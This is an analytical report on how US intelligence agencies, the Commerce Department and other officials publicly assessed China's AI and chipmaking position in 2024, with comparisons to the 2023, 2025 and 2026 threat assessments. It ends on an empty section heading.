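# Public US government assessments of Chinese AI capability in 2024

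## Who spoke for the US government, and what "behind in AI" can mean

In 2024 several parts of the US government publicly compared China with the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). The intelligence agencies did so in their annual report on threats to the country, and the Commerce Department did so while defending its limits on chip sales. The Pentagon and the White House also made statements. Witnesses before Congress, some of them officials but many not, gave further estimates. The heads of the leading American AI companies gave their views in the same months, which raises the question of whether officials were more or less alarmed than executives.

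Estimates of how far China is behind the US in AI depend on who is speaking and what they mean by "behind". An official thinking of chip factories and an executive thinking of chatbots can give very different numbers of years without disagreeing.

### The situation in early 2024

At the start of 2024, just over a year had passed since the American company OpenAI brought large language models to a mass public with ChatGPT. These are AI models trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The US had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department had tightened the controls in October 2023. The Chinese company Huawei had released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was still answering questions about it in 2024.

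"7-nanometre" is the name of a process node, a generation of chip manufacturing. The number no longer measures any specific part of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer generation, whose chips fit more transistors into the same area and use less electricity per calculation. For the most advanced nodes, manufacturers use EUV lithography, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China.

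The 2022 controls restrict China's purchases of both finished chips for advanced computing and the goods needed to make them, according to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release announcing them from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. They also restrict goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. A seller needs a licence to supply a factory in China that makes logic chips, the kind that do the calculating, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with modern transistor designs. Separate thresholds cover two kinds of memory chip. The bureau presumes it will refuse a licence if the factory belongs to a Chinese company, and decides case by case if it belongs to a multinational. Americans also need a licence to help some of these factories in person. Huawei's 7-nanometre chip was therefore well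 past the threshold at which Commerce had tried to cut off chipmaking tools.

### Which statements carry the most weight

The most authoritative public source is the Annual Threat Assessment, the unclassified report in which the US intelligence agencies (together, the intelligence community) jointly state the main threats to the country. Congress required it in Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, and the requirement is now part of the U.S. Code. The Director of National Intelligence must send an assessment of worldwide threats to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday of each February. The Director must prepare it in coordination with the heads of the agencies, so no single department can use it to publish its own position.

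The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) dated the 2024 *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* 5 February, the day it was due. The assessment covers information available up to 22 January, which was seven weeks old when ODNI (2024) released the text to the public on 11 March. The agencies wrote mainly about the coming year, so the lack of a five-year forecast for Chinese AI would not show that they expected no change.

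Coordination can make the wording bland, because every agency has to accept it. But the agencies sometimes publish their disagreements. On the origin of COVID-19, ODNI reported that the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, the Energy Department and the FBI favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA and one other agency could not decide. The technology passages record no such disagreement, which is weak evidence that the agencies broadly agreed about them, or at least that nobody felt strongly enough to insist on a dissent.

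Classified judgments may differ from these public ones. Congress wants the report itself unclassified and allows a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods. The same provision of the U.S. Code allows a closed hearing after the open one for the same reason. The National Intelligence Council offered policymakers more information "in a classified setting". The public cannot tell whether officials expressed more or less concern there. The uncertainty is probably greatest for things China hides, such as a chip factory's output or a programme of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It matters less for a model that a Chinese company has released, because anyone can test it.

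A single department's report, such as the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, comes next. Staff draft it carefully, and the department is responsible for all of it. But it reflects the view of one institution with a mission and a budget to defend, and other agencies may not share that view.

A cabinet secretary's interview and an official's testimony to Congress rank below the written reports, though which of the two ranks higher is arguable. A secretary heads the department, so her interview is good evidence of what the department wants the public to hear. It is weaker evidence for a number, since she may be improvising. Officials prepare their testimony, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, reviews some of it. OMB (2021) told agencies to submit testimony involving legislation in advance so that it could check the text against the president's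 policies. It also reviews testimony for budget hearings, according to *Voluntary Testimony by Executive Branch Officials* (Wilhelm, 2019).

Clearance makes testimony a better guide to the administration's position, but it doesn't make that position correct. Wilhelm warns that an official's willingness to appear does not ensure that the testimony will be "candid, complete, or correct", and he lists national security and intelligence among the subjects on which officials are most likely to hold back in public. Agency heads also depend on Congress for annual funding, so an official who describes a Chinese threat to the committee that funds the response may be sincere but still has a reason to choose the more worrying of two defensible numbers.

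Most House committees rarely put witnesses under oath, according to *House Committee Hearings*, a guide by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service. An oath also matters less than it sounds, because a knowingly false statement at a congressional hearing can be a crime even without one, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison (Congressional Research Service, 2024). That threat may deter a lie about a document or a meeting, but it can do little about an estimate that China is two years behind, because a prosecutor could hardly prove the estimate false.

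An outside expert's testimony is the weakest evidence of what the government thought, because it is not a government position, even though the witness may know more about AI than anyone in the administration. Committees choose their witnesses, and a Senate committee may invite only people with a particular point of view, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The service's *House Committee Hearings* says House committees have the same freedom and draw on universities, businesses and interest groups. A series of alarmed witnesses may therefore mostly reflect whom the committee's staff chose to invite. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to hold hearings on China and send recommendations to lawmakers, and it does not speak for the administration either.

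### What "probably" means in an intelligence report

Intelligence analysts use certain everyday words, known as estimative language, to express fixed ranges of probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), ties two parallel sets of these terms to seven ranges.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
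| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable, probably |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

In the 2024 assessment, the agencies wrote that China "probably" will reach world-class status in most areas of space technology by 2030, and that its economic growth "almost certainly" will continue slowing. On the directive's scale, "probably" leaves at least a 20% chance that the judgment is wrong, while "almost certainly" leaves at most 5%.

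ODNI urges analysts to keep to one set of terms and requires a disclaimer from those who mix them. The agencies mixed them in 2024, using "probably" and "almost certainly" in consecutive sentences about the PLA. The table of contents of ODNI's assessment lists no key to the terms, so a reader unfamiliar with the directive could easily take "probably" to mean "yes".

Analysts also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. They can call an event likely but have low confidence in that judgment if it is based on two weak reports. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse the two.

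A more basic limit is that the scale measures how likely analysts think a claim is to be true, not the size of a gap between countries. If the agencies wrote that China "probably" trails the United States in AI, readers would learn that the agencies put the chance at 55 to 80 percent, but not whether China trails by a month or a decade. Many sentences in threat reports also give no probability, because they often use "may", "could" or "seeks to", which are not on the scale.

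The directive binds only the intelligence agencies, so when a cabinet secretary or a professor says "probably" to a committee, the word has no defined probability range. The directive also bars analysts from shaping their judgments to favour a policy, and no such rule applies to a secretary defending her department's export controls. This is a large part of the reason to rank the Annual Threat Assessment first.

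### Four things a country can be behind in

Speakers in 2024 said "AI" and meant at least four different things.

1. Chip manufacturing: how advanced a chip the country's own factories can make, in good quality and large numbers. The usual measure is the process node, or the years since a rival reached the same node.
2. Compute: how much computing power, mostly from specialised chips, the country's developers can actually use to train and run AI models. They may have bought the chips abroad. The natural measure is a ratio, such as a tenth of the rival's total.
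3. The best models: how capable the country's strongest AI system is. For general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day (frontier models), the usual measure is the time lag, meaning the months or years between the first US system to reach a level of performance and the first Chinese one to reach it.
4. Adoption: how widely firms, government and the military put AI to use. Civil and military adoption can differ a good deal. Surveys can catch some of the civil part, while armed forces hide much of what they do.

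An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Country A's chip factories reached a certain process node in 2019, and country B's reach it in 2024, so B trails by five years in chip manufacturing. But B's companies bought foreign chips before A banned the sale, and they own 100,000 good ones to A's million, which gives B a tenth of A's compute. In January a laboratory in A uses 10,000 chips to train the best model in the world. A laboratory in B uses 10,000 of its own country's chips, studies the research A's scientists have published, and matches the model in July. B therefore trails by six months in models. B's factories and hospitals then put such models to work faster than A's do, so B is ahead in civil adoption.

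A politician in A could truthfully say that B is five years behind, or six months behind, or in front.

The six-month lag may not last. Suppose A's next model takes 200,000 chips to train. B does not own that many, and its factories cannot make good substitutes. The lag will grow unless B's researchers find a method that needs fewer chips or its companies obtain more of them. A weakness in manufacturing can thus take years to show up in the models, and a small gap today could later grow, or disappear if researchers find such a method.

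### Three things "alarm" can mean

People comparing the same thing can still be alarmed for different reasons. One thinks the gap is small now. Another thinks it is large but expects it to close. A third may think it is large and stable but still worry because the consequences would be terrible if it closed.

These are separate beliefs, and different evidence bears on them. Anyone with a fair test and access to the models can check a claim about the present gap in models. A claim that the gap will close is a forecast, which can be checked against later measurements. The belief about stakes depends on what the speaker thinks advanced AI could do for an army or an economy, so measuring the gap can't test it. Anyone asking whether officials were "more alarmed" than company leaders therefore needs to specify in which sense, and whether the alarm was about chips, compute, models or adoption. Both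 lists apply to every statement discussed below.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 2022 export controls, the officials it quoted spoke of military modernisation and surveillance, and the release also mentioned weapons of mass destruction. These were warnings about the stakes, and nobody in the release estimated how far behind China was in anything. At a briefing six days later, the bureau described its aim in the words of the National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, as to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported. His phrase implies an American lead but does not give its size. In the release, Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler did give a date, saying that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030". This describes China's goal, and she did not say whether she expected China to reach it.

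## What the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment said

The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment discussed Chinese AI in five parts: the sections on China's technology, military, influence operations and intelligence operations, and a later section called "Disruptive Technology". It mostly covered what China wanted from AI and how China was using it. It did not estimate how far Chinese AI was behind or ahead of American AI, or rank Chinese large language models against American ones.

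### The 2024 passages on Chinese AI

In the technology section, ODNI said China wants to become a world superpower in science and technology and uses both legal and illegal means to get there faster. These include investment, recruitment, academic collaboration, cyber operations and the theft of intellectual property. AI is one of five priority fields, along with energy, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors. The agencies also reported that a large state-owned enterprise had signalled in 2023 that it would put at least $13.7 billion into emerging industries, including AI, and that China had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative to win foreign support for its ideas on how to govern the technology.

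The $13.7 billion is poor evidence of China's AI capability. The company planned to spread it across AI, advanced chips, biotechnology and new materials, and the agencies did not say how much would go to AI or give a comparable American figure. They also did not name the company or say over how many years it would spend the money.

The passage on chips is more informative. The agencies wrote that China was making progress on 7-nanometre chips with equipment it already had, but would "face challenges achieving high-quality, high-volume production of cutting-edge chips" without EUV lithography. This judgment about manufacturing is fairly reassuring for Washington. But the 7-nanometre chips in question were for mobile phones and cryptocurrency mining, and the agencies did not mention the processors used to train AI models. They also did not say how many years Chinese factories trailed the leaders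 or how many foreign chips Chinese developers already owned, so a reader cannot work out China's computing capacity from the passage.

The agencies projected that China would make 40 percent of all 28-nanometre chips, an older type, by 2025, based on the number of new factories due to open in the next two years. None of their statements about AI includes a figure for capability or a similar explanation, perhaps partly because factories are easier to count than a model's abilities.

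In the military section, ODNI wrote that the PLA "is researching various applications for AI", including missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems. "Researching" is more cautious than the wording one sentence earlier, where ODNI described the PLA as "developing and deploying" new technologies to handle information at machine speed. The Pentagon's own report on the PLA covers military AI at more length.

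The statement on influence operations is also modest. The agencies said China was becoming more sophisticated, "including experimenting with generative AI" (AI that produces text, images, sound or video). They then gave the example of TikTok accounts, run by a Chinese propaganda arm, that reportedly targeted candidates of both parties around the 2022 midterm elections. They did not say that those accounts used AI.

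The agencies were firmer about espionage. They said China was "rapidly expanding and improving its AI and big data analytics capabilities for intelligence operations", and that its intelligence officers would try to use more data collection and advanced analysis against political targets abroad. They did not say whether China was improving from a low base or a high one.

The longest discussion of AI comes about twenty pages later, under "Disruptive Technology". The agencies wrote that AI was entering its "industrial age", with potentially huge economic effects "for both winners and followers". They warned of deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. They said generative AI could also help a country discover and design new technologies, strengthening it economically and strategically. They reported that China was pursuing AI for smart cities, mass surveillance, healthcare,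 drug discovery and "intelligent weapons platforms". As evidence on drug discovery, they noted that Chinese researchers had called generative AI's contribution "revolutionary", which shows the researchers' enthusiasm but not whether AI had helped develop any drug.

This section also contains the only direct statement on how good Chinese AI was. ODNI wrote that Chinese companies were "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analysis and mass surveillance technology.

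### What "world leaders" covers and what it leaves out

Voice recognition turns speech into text or identifies the speaker. Image recognition identifies faces and objects, and video analytics does much the same for video, for example by tracking one person across many cameras. A system can excel at these perception tasks without being able to write a paragraph or a computer program, as large language models do. Most people who talked about an AI race in 2024 had those models in mind.

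"World leaders" is also a looser phrase than "the world leader", because companies from several countries can be world leaders in the same field at once. The agencies did not say whether American firms were behind, level with or ahead of Chinese ones. They cited no test, market share or ranking, and used no estimative language to indicate how probable the claim was.

The assessment mixes adoption with technical quality by including mass surveillance. In the section on cyber threats, the agencies wrote that China "leads the world in applying surveillance and censorship" to monitor its own people, which is a claim about use. A government that installs cameras throughout the country is a very large customer for its companies and gives them a lot of footage to learn from, so the lead in use probably contributes to the lead in quality, but a country could have one without the other.

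Of the four areas in which a country can be behind, the agencies addressed all but the amount of compute China has. They described chip manufacturing qualitatively, without estimating a gap in years. Their discussion of the best models covered perception but not language. On adoption, they ranked China first in surveillance and listed other uses without saying how widespread any of them was.

The phrase "already world leaders" does not support the claim that China had caught up in AI generally, and the passage on EUV lithography does not support the claim that Chinese AI was far behind. The intelligence community endorsed neither claim in this report.

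### Why a threat report gives no gap

Congress wants an assessment of threats, and the agencies concentrated on the next year. A typical section on a country describes what its leaders want, what tools they have, and what they have recently done or will probably do next, which helps officials decide what to guard against. A mediocre language model is enough for a Chinese propaganda office to write fake posts in fluent English, so the danger to an American election is about the same whether the best Chinese model is six months or three years behind the best American one.

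Measuring the gap between Chinese and American AI requires choosing a set of tasks, running both countries' systems on them under the same conditions, and comparing the results or the dates at which each side reached a given score. Half of that work concerns American systems, which are outside the scope of a foreign threat assessment.

This explains much, but not all, of the omission, because the agencies do make comparisons when they want to. In the same 2024 report, ODNI wrote that China "now rivals the United States" in DNA-sequencing equipment and some basic research. The agencies also thought new North Korean drones were probably limited compared with the American aircraft they resembled. A year later, ODNI wrote that Russian chipmakers had mastered production only down to 65 nanometres and hoped to mass-produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030, "significantly behind global leaders". The assessment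 of Chinese AI lacks a similar sentence giving the level reached, a target, a date and a comparison with the leaders.

The agencies could have written that Chinese language models trailed American ones if they had agreed on it and thought it worth including. Secrecy might explain their silence on military systems, but it hardly explains their silence on models that companies had already released. In January 2024 the agencies may still have thought of chatbots as a commercial matter, or they may have had no common view of how Chinese chatbots compared with American ones, and the public has no way to tell which.

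### Haines before the Senate

Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines presented the report to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 11 March 2024. In *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (Haines, 2024), she described AI as part of President Xi Jinping's plan to rescue an economy struggling with youth unemployment of around 14.9 percent, heavy local debts, a shrinking property market and an ageing population. She said Xi was counting on investment in AI, robotics, advanced manufacturing and high-performance computing to raise productivity, and was "increasingly concerned" about America's ability to interfere.

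In Haines's account, the United States is the stronger party because it can obstruct China's plans and Xi knows it can. She said China would try harder to innovate at home, acquire or steal technology, and control important supply chains. Chinese leaders, she said, had also begun to retaliate against US economic measures in ways that imposed some cost on American companies while limiting the damage to China. She did not say whether the technology plan was working, and she did not compare the two countries' AI.

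Her other, more urgent point about AI was that people running foreign influence operations no longer needed to master a language to produce believable false content, because they could use generative AI. She noted that voters would go to the polls in more than 60 elections that year. She attributed the danger to "states and non-state actors" and did not single out China. Her warning would apply even if every good model were American, since the tools are widely available and a foreign propagandist could use an American one.

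Haines also asked the senators to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a law on gathering foreign intelligence that would expire on 19 April unless Congress acted. She told them that information gathered under it had been "essential" in preparing the assessment. Seeking renewal gave her some reason to stress threats, but it did not lead her to exaggerate Chinese AI, which took up a few sentences of a long statement that also covered Ukraine, Gaza and fentanyl.

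### The wording from 2023 to 2026

The agencies must produce the assessment every year, so readers can compare the wording across editions. The table shows what the agencies wrote about Chinese AI in four editions. For 2023 and 2025, it covers the sections on China.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information up to | 18 January | 22 January | 18 March | 14 March |
| State of Chinese AI | Rapidly improving | World leaders in recognition and surveillance | Same, plus a "boom" in generative AI | "Most capable competitor" |
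| China's aim in AI | Not stated | A priority field | To displace the US by 2030 | To displace the US by 2030 |
| American position | Not stated | Not stated | Lead implied | Lead stated |
| Size of the gap | None given | None given | None given | None given |

The 2023 edition, released on 8 March 2023 (ODNI 2023), gave AI a single bullet point in its China section, at the end of the passage on influence operations. ODNI wrote that China was rapidly expanding and improving its AI and data analysis, "which could expand beyond domestic use". The 2024 line on espionage repeats the first half of this almost word for word but replaces the second half with "for intelligence operations". The agencies went from describing possible use abroad to stating an intelligence purpose as fact, and they did not explain the change.

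The agencies also wrote of China's "diplomatic and technological dominance" in 2024, where they had written "economic, technological, and diplomatic influence" in the corresponding sentence of the 2023 report. "Dominance" is a much stronger claim, and it does not fit well with the technology section of the 2024 report, which describes China as struggling to make the best chips.

In 2023, however, ODNI had called China "the top threat to U.S. technological competitiveness", a phrase absent from the 2024 edition. It also said in 2023 that China led the world in building new chip factories, but explained that export controls were pushing it towards simpler chips. Judging by these passages, the agencies sounded less worried about Chinese technology in general in 2024 than in 2023, though more interested in AI.

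The 2025 edition has the strongest language about China's intentions. In 2024 the agencies wrote that China was seeking to become a science and technology superpower. In 2025 ODNI wrote that China was taking an "aggressive" approach and meant to "surpass the United States", and that it "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030".

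The "almost certainly" applies only to the existence of the strategy, not to its chance of success. Thea Rozman Kendler of the Commerce Department had already cited much the same goal in 2022.

In 2025 the agencies added that China was experiencing a boom in generative AI, with many Chinese models appearing quickly. This was the first time they discussed the country's own generative models as a group in these China sections, but they did not rate the models or name any model or company. They also wrote that the PLA "probably" planned to use large language models for deception, fake news, imitating people and supporting attack networks.

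The agencies strengthened their wording on influence operations after the evidence had clearly grown. In 2024 they wrote of "experimenting", but they later cited an actual case from that year, in which pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion in the United States.

The 2025 Annual Threat Assessment repeated word for word the 2024 sentence about world leaders in voice and image recognition. Analysts may have checked the sentence and found it still true, or they may equally have just carried it over, so it is risky to treat it as new evidence of China's standing in 2025.

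In 2024 the agencies expected China to have trouble making "cutting-edge chips" in quantity. In 2025 they expected trouble with "these chips", which in context means 7-nanometre chips. Read literally, the new wording is less favourable to China, because China had already made 7-nanometre chips in small numbers. But ODNI added that Chinese researchers were exploring ways to reach 3 nanometres with deep ultraviolet machines, an older kind of chip-printing equipment that China had already bought.

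### The 2026 edition

Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence under President Trump, presented the next edition to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 18 March 2026, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The agencies gave technology its own chapter, with parts on AI and quantum computing. They called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and noted that armed forces had already used it in recent conflicts to help with targeting and speed up decisions.

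In this chapter, ODNI ranked the United States first in AI and China second. It wrote of "the leading position of the U.S. in AI innovation, including advanced chip design", and called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space". This ranking is useful and much clearer than anything in the 2024 report, but it doesn't show how far behind China is.

The agencies again gave 2030 as the year by which China aims to take the lead in AI, this time without the qualifier "almost certainly". They said China was "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad, using its large pool of talent, its data, government money and foreign partnerships. They did not compare how fast China and the United States were adopting AI. They also said China was accelerating its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI.

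The 2026 edition omits the earlier sentence calling Chinese firms world leaders in recognition and surveillance, along with the discussion of 7-nanometre chips and the PLA's plans for language models. It reveals less about the intelligence community's view of Chinese chipmaking than the 2024 edition did.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described AI as a major subtheme and observed that the agencies increasingly discussed it in strategic as well as technical terms. It also said that they skipped disinformation, which is nearly right. The word still appears in a list of Russia's tools, but the assessment has nothing like the previous year's example of Chinese news anchors. Haines had stressed this warning about AI most in 2024, and two years later it had almost disappeared from the public assessment, although the tools for making false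 content had not become less capable.

### Evidence, politics or format

The agencies gave AI more prominence over these four years, and from 2025 they wrote more directly of a contest with China for first place. They first described AI as a technology that might produce "winners and followers", and later placed it at the centre of a contest for global power. But they became, if anything, calmer about the present gap, and ended by stating an American lead that they had not mentioned in 2024. In 2026 they wrote that other powers' "robust progress" was challenging American advantages, but they did not forecast whether the gap would close.

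New evidence explains part of the change. The agencies reported in 2025 that Chinese companies had released many generative models and that pro-China accounts had used AI-generated presenters. Neither finding depends on a secret source or a political point of view.

In the 2024 assessment, the list of China's AI uses and the claim about world leaders appeared under "Disruptive Technology", among the issues that cross borders. The 2025 assessment had no such section, and the agencies moved both into the pages on China. Comparing only the China sections therefore shows a jump in attention to AI that partly reflects this rearrangement. The 2023 edition also has a separate section on developments in technology, so the single bullet is not a fair count of the whole report.

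The new AI chapter in 2026 may also have made a ranking more likely, because in it the agencies have to cover everyone who builds AI, including Americans. In a section on China, they describe what China wants and does, and mention the United States mainly as a target. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because "Disruptive Technology" was also organised by subject and included no ranking in 2024.

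The change of administration is the hardest factor to judge. The sharper language on China's intentions appeared in the first edition after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, which suggests the change may have mattered. However, the agencies had already begun to write more about AI, and had moved from "influence" to "dominance", between two editions under President Biden. Between the two editions under Trump, they became milder about China in some respects. The 2026 edition would not have helped a White House that simply wanted China to seem more frightening. In it, ODNI wrote that China valued a productive and stable economic relationship with the United States, and cautioned against "thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us".

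A commentary in The National Interest (2026), a foreign policy magazine, praised the 2026 assessment as sharper than the administration's other strategy documents but complained that it hedged on the most pressing threats, such as Chinese and other cyber operations, a crisis over Taiwan, and Europe.

The drafts, which would show who changed which words and why, are not public, and neither is the underlying intelligence. The agencies may have dropped "world leaders" in 2026 because American companies had caught up in recognition, because recognition no longer seemed important, or because an editor had to fit China into one paragraph. The published editions are compatible with all three reasons, which have quite different implications for how China stood.

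## What the Commerce Department said, and why it spoke mostly of chips

In December 2023 and April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave the American lead over China in years, which the intelligence agencies avoided doing. Her April figure was for the chip in one Huawei phone, and it is hard to tell what she was comparing in December. She also said that America had better AI models, but gave no number for that lead.

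| Date | Setting | What she compared | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | House Science Committee | China's output of 7-nanometre chips | None given |
| 2 December 2023 | Reagan National Defense Forum | Chip design, perhaps AI as well | "A couple of years" |
| 26 February 2024 | Speech at a think tank | Chip design, chipmaking, language models | None given |
| 21 April 2024 | *60 Minutes* | The chip in Huawei's phone | "Years" |
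| 22 May 2024 | NPR interview | AI models and companies | None given |
| December 2024 | *Wall Street Journal* interview | Chips, including those in Huawei's phone | None given |

### What "a couple of years" referred to

In September 2023, members of the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology asked Raimondo about Huawei's new phone. Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears* that she said the department had no evidence that China "can manufacture seven nanometre [chips] at scale". This claim was narrow. China had plainly made some of these chips, since the phone was on sale, and she did not say how many would count as "scale" or how hard her officials had looked. She was more worried that day about America, which she called "vulnerable" because it bought all its leading-edge chips from factories abroad.

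Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made her better-known remark on 2 December 2023 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly meeting of politicians, commanders and executives in California. "We're a couple of years ahead of China," she said, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023). "No way are we gonna let them catch up."

Reporters at the forum quoted different parts of her answer, which makes it harder to tell what she meant America was ahead in. In The Washington Times (2023), the remark follows a claim that America leads the world in advanced semiconductor design. Agence France-Presse, in a report copied into a blog post, Mesazona's *US Commerce Chief Gina Raimondo Warns against China 'Threat'* (2023), also quoted her as saying, just before the line on chip design, that America leads the world in artificial intelligence. In Breaking Defense's version, she went on to talk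 about denying China "this stuff", which she said meant supercomputing, AI technology and AI chips.

The safest reading is that she meant chip design, the nearest subject, though she may have meant all the subjects together. She almost certainly was not reporting a measured time lag between American and Chinese models. The Commerce Department (2023) had announced the session as a fireside chat, and "a couple of years" sounds conversational. Quoting it as an official estimate that Chinese AI was two years behind reads far more into the remark than she said.

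She thought the present gap was comfortable but that losing it would have terrible consequences. At the forum, she said that this technology in the wrong hands was as deadly as any weapon America could provide, and called China "the biggest threat we've ever had". "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," she added (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*).

### Leading in AI without making the chips

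Raimondo gave her fullest account of why chips matter to AI on 26 February 2024, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She was discussing the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and research. She said that training a single large language model takes tens of thousands of leading-edge chips, and added, "You can't lead in AI if you don't lead in making leading-edge chips" (CSIS transcript, *Secretary Raimondo*, 2024).

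A few sentences later she said that America leads in large language models and that it makes none of the leading-edge chips it needs. Together, these statements contradict the rule she had just stated. American companies were leading in AI by designing chips at home and having factories in Asia make them.

She probably meant that a country can't count on *staying* ahead while it depends on foreign factories, which is a reasonable worry about Taiwan. *One Year Later*, the Commerce Department's own account of the speech, quotes a milder version, in which the chip programme must succeed "if we want to continue to lead in AI". She raised the same worry the next month when she announced a subsidy for Intel, saying in remarks published by the department that America led in designing AI chips and systems but relied on a small number of overseas factories.

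The stronger version matters because listeners could easily misapply it to China, concluding that Chinese companies can't lead in AI because Chinese factories can't make the best chips. American companies had built the best models in the world on imported chips, so a weak chip industry holds back a country's AI companies only if someone also stops them from importing chips, as the export controls are meant to do.

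At CSIS, Raimondo gave no figure for how far China trailed. She said China was putting $100 billion or more into its chip industry, "depending on who you listen to", and that the sums looked "pretty scary" on paper. But she said the US need not match China dollar for dollar, because the big customers for leading-edge chips, such as Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, are American. She gave firmer numbers for the US, which she expected to go from making none of the world's leading-edge logic chips to making roughly 20 percent by the end of the decade.

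### Estevez on Huawei's chipmaker

Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 March 2024. The committee called the hearing to discuss "Denying Chinese Military Our Technology" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Countering China on the World Stage*, 2024). Its chairman, Michael McCaul, asked whether Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, had broken American law by making the processor in Huawei's phone.

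Estevez answered, "Potentially, yes," according to Bloomberg Law's *SMIC 'Potentially' Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says* (2024). He said he would assume that SMIC had made the chip, but would not say whether his bureau was investigating. SMIC had used American equipment obtained before the bureau tightened its controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024).

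Estevez also repeated that SMIC's 7-nanometre process was "low-yield", as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’ broke US law*. This may be the most useful technical remark that anyone at Commerce made about China that spring, though he gave no percentage. Yield is the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. The process node indicates how good a factory's best chip can be, while yield helps determine how many good chips it can make and at what cost. A country that wants tens of thousands of processors for one training run needs both an advanced node and a high enough yield.

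Low yield also hurts AI chips more than phone chips, because AI processors are much bigger. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall on the wafer at random and the share of working chips is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip. Take an invented factory with half a defect per square centimetre. About 61 percent of its phone chips work if each covers one square centimetre. If it makes AI processors of six square centimetres on the same machines, about 5 percent work. Real manufacturers do better than this, since they can switch off the faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest. Still, a phone full of 7-nanometre circuits is weaker evidence than it looks that China could mass-produce AI processors.

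### "Years behind"

Huawei had launched the phone while Raimondo was visiting China in August 2023, and Lesley Stahl of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* suggested to her that this was "kind of in your face". Raimondo disagreed. In the interview, broadcast on 21 April 2024, she said the phone showed that "the export controls are working", because its chip was "years behind what we have in the United States". She added that America had the most sophisticated semiconductors in the world and had "out-innovated China" (CBS News, *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production*, 2024).

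"Well, 'we,' you mean Taiwan?" Stahl asked. "Fair," said Raimondo.

Given that concession, the "years" measure the gap between a Chinese factory and a Taiwanese one that works for American designers, not between Chinese and American manufacturing, because in April 2024 no American factory was making the most advanced chips either. The chip also ran a phone, so the comparison doesn't cover AI processors or models.

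Her evidence that the controls worked was also thin. The Huawei chip was behind the best chips in the world, but China had been behind before the October 2022 controls too. Showing that the controls were responsible would require some idea of where SMIC would have been without them. If the gap was five years both before and after the controls, they may have stopped China from narrowing it or may have done nothing.

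Commerce looked worse by a measure other than the one she chose. *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'* (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024) pointed out that the chip was generations ahead of where Washington had hoped to halt China. It was poor compared with Taiwan's best, but the 2022 rules were meant to stop China from making such a chip at all. The Biden administration did begin a review of the chip, but Asia Financial wrote after the interview that details of the review "have been scant".

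A month later Raimondo made her plainest public comparison of AI itself. An NPR interviewer asked whether the US could win a race between American and Chinese models of AI. "America is winning now, right?" she said. "Our models are the most sophisticated." In the transcript, Tri States Public Radio's *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"* (2024), she also called the American position "dominant" and said she had "every confidence" that it would last. She did not name any Chinese model or cite any test.

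In an interview with TIME the day before, she had again spoken about the stakes of AI. Henshall (2024), in *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future*, reported that even she was startled by the pace of progress, having used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in February 2023 to write a speech "alarmingly close" to her own prose. She said she worried "a lot" about such technology in the wrong hands, including its use for cybercrime and bioterrorism, and that the best protection was for America always to keep its lead.

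### From chips to models

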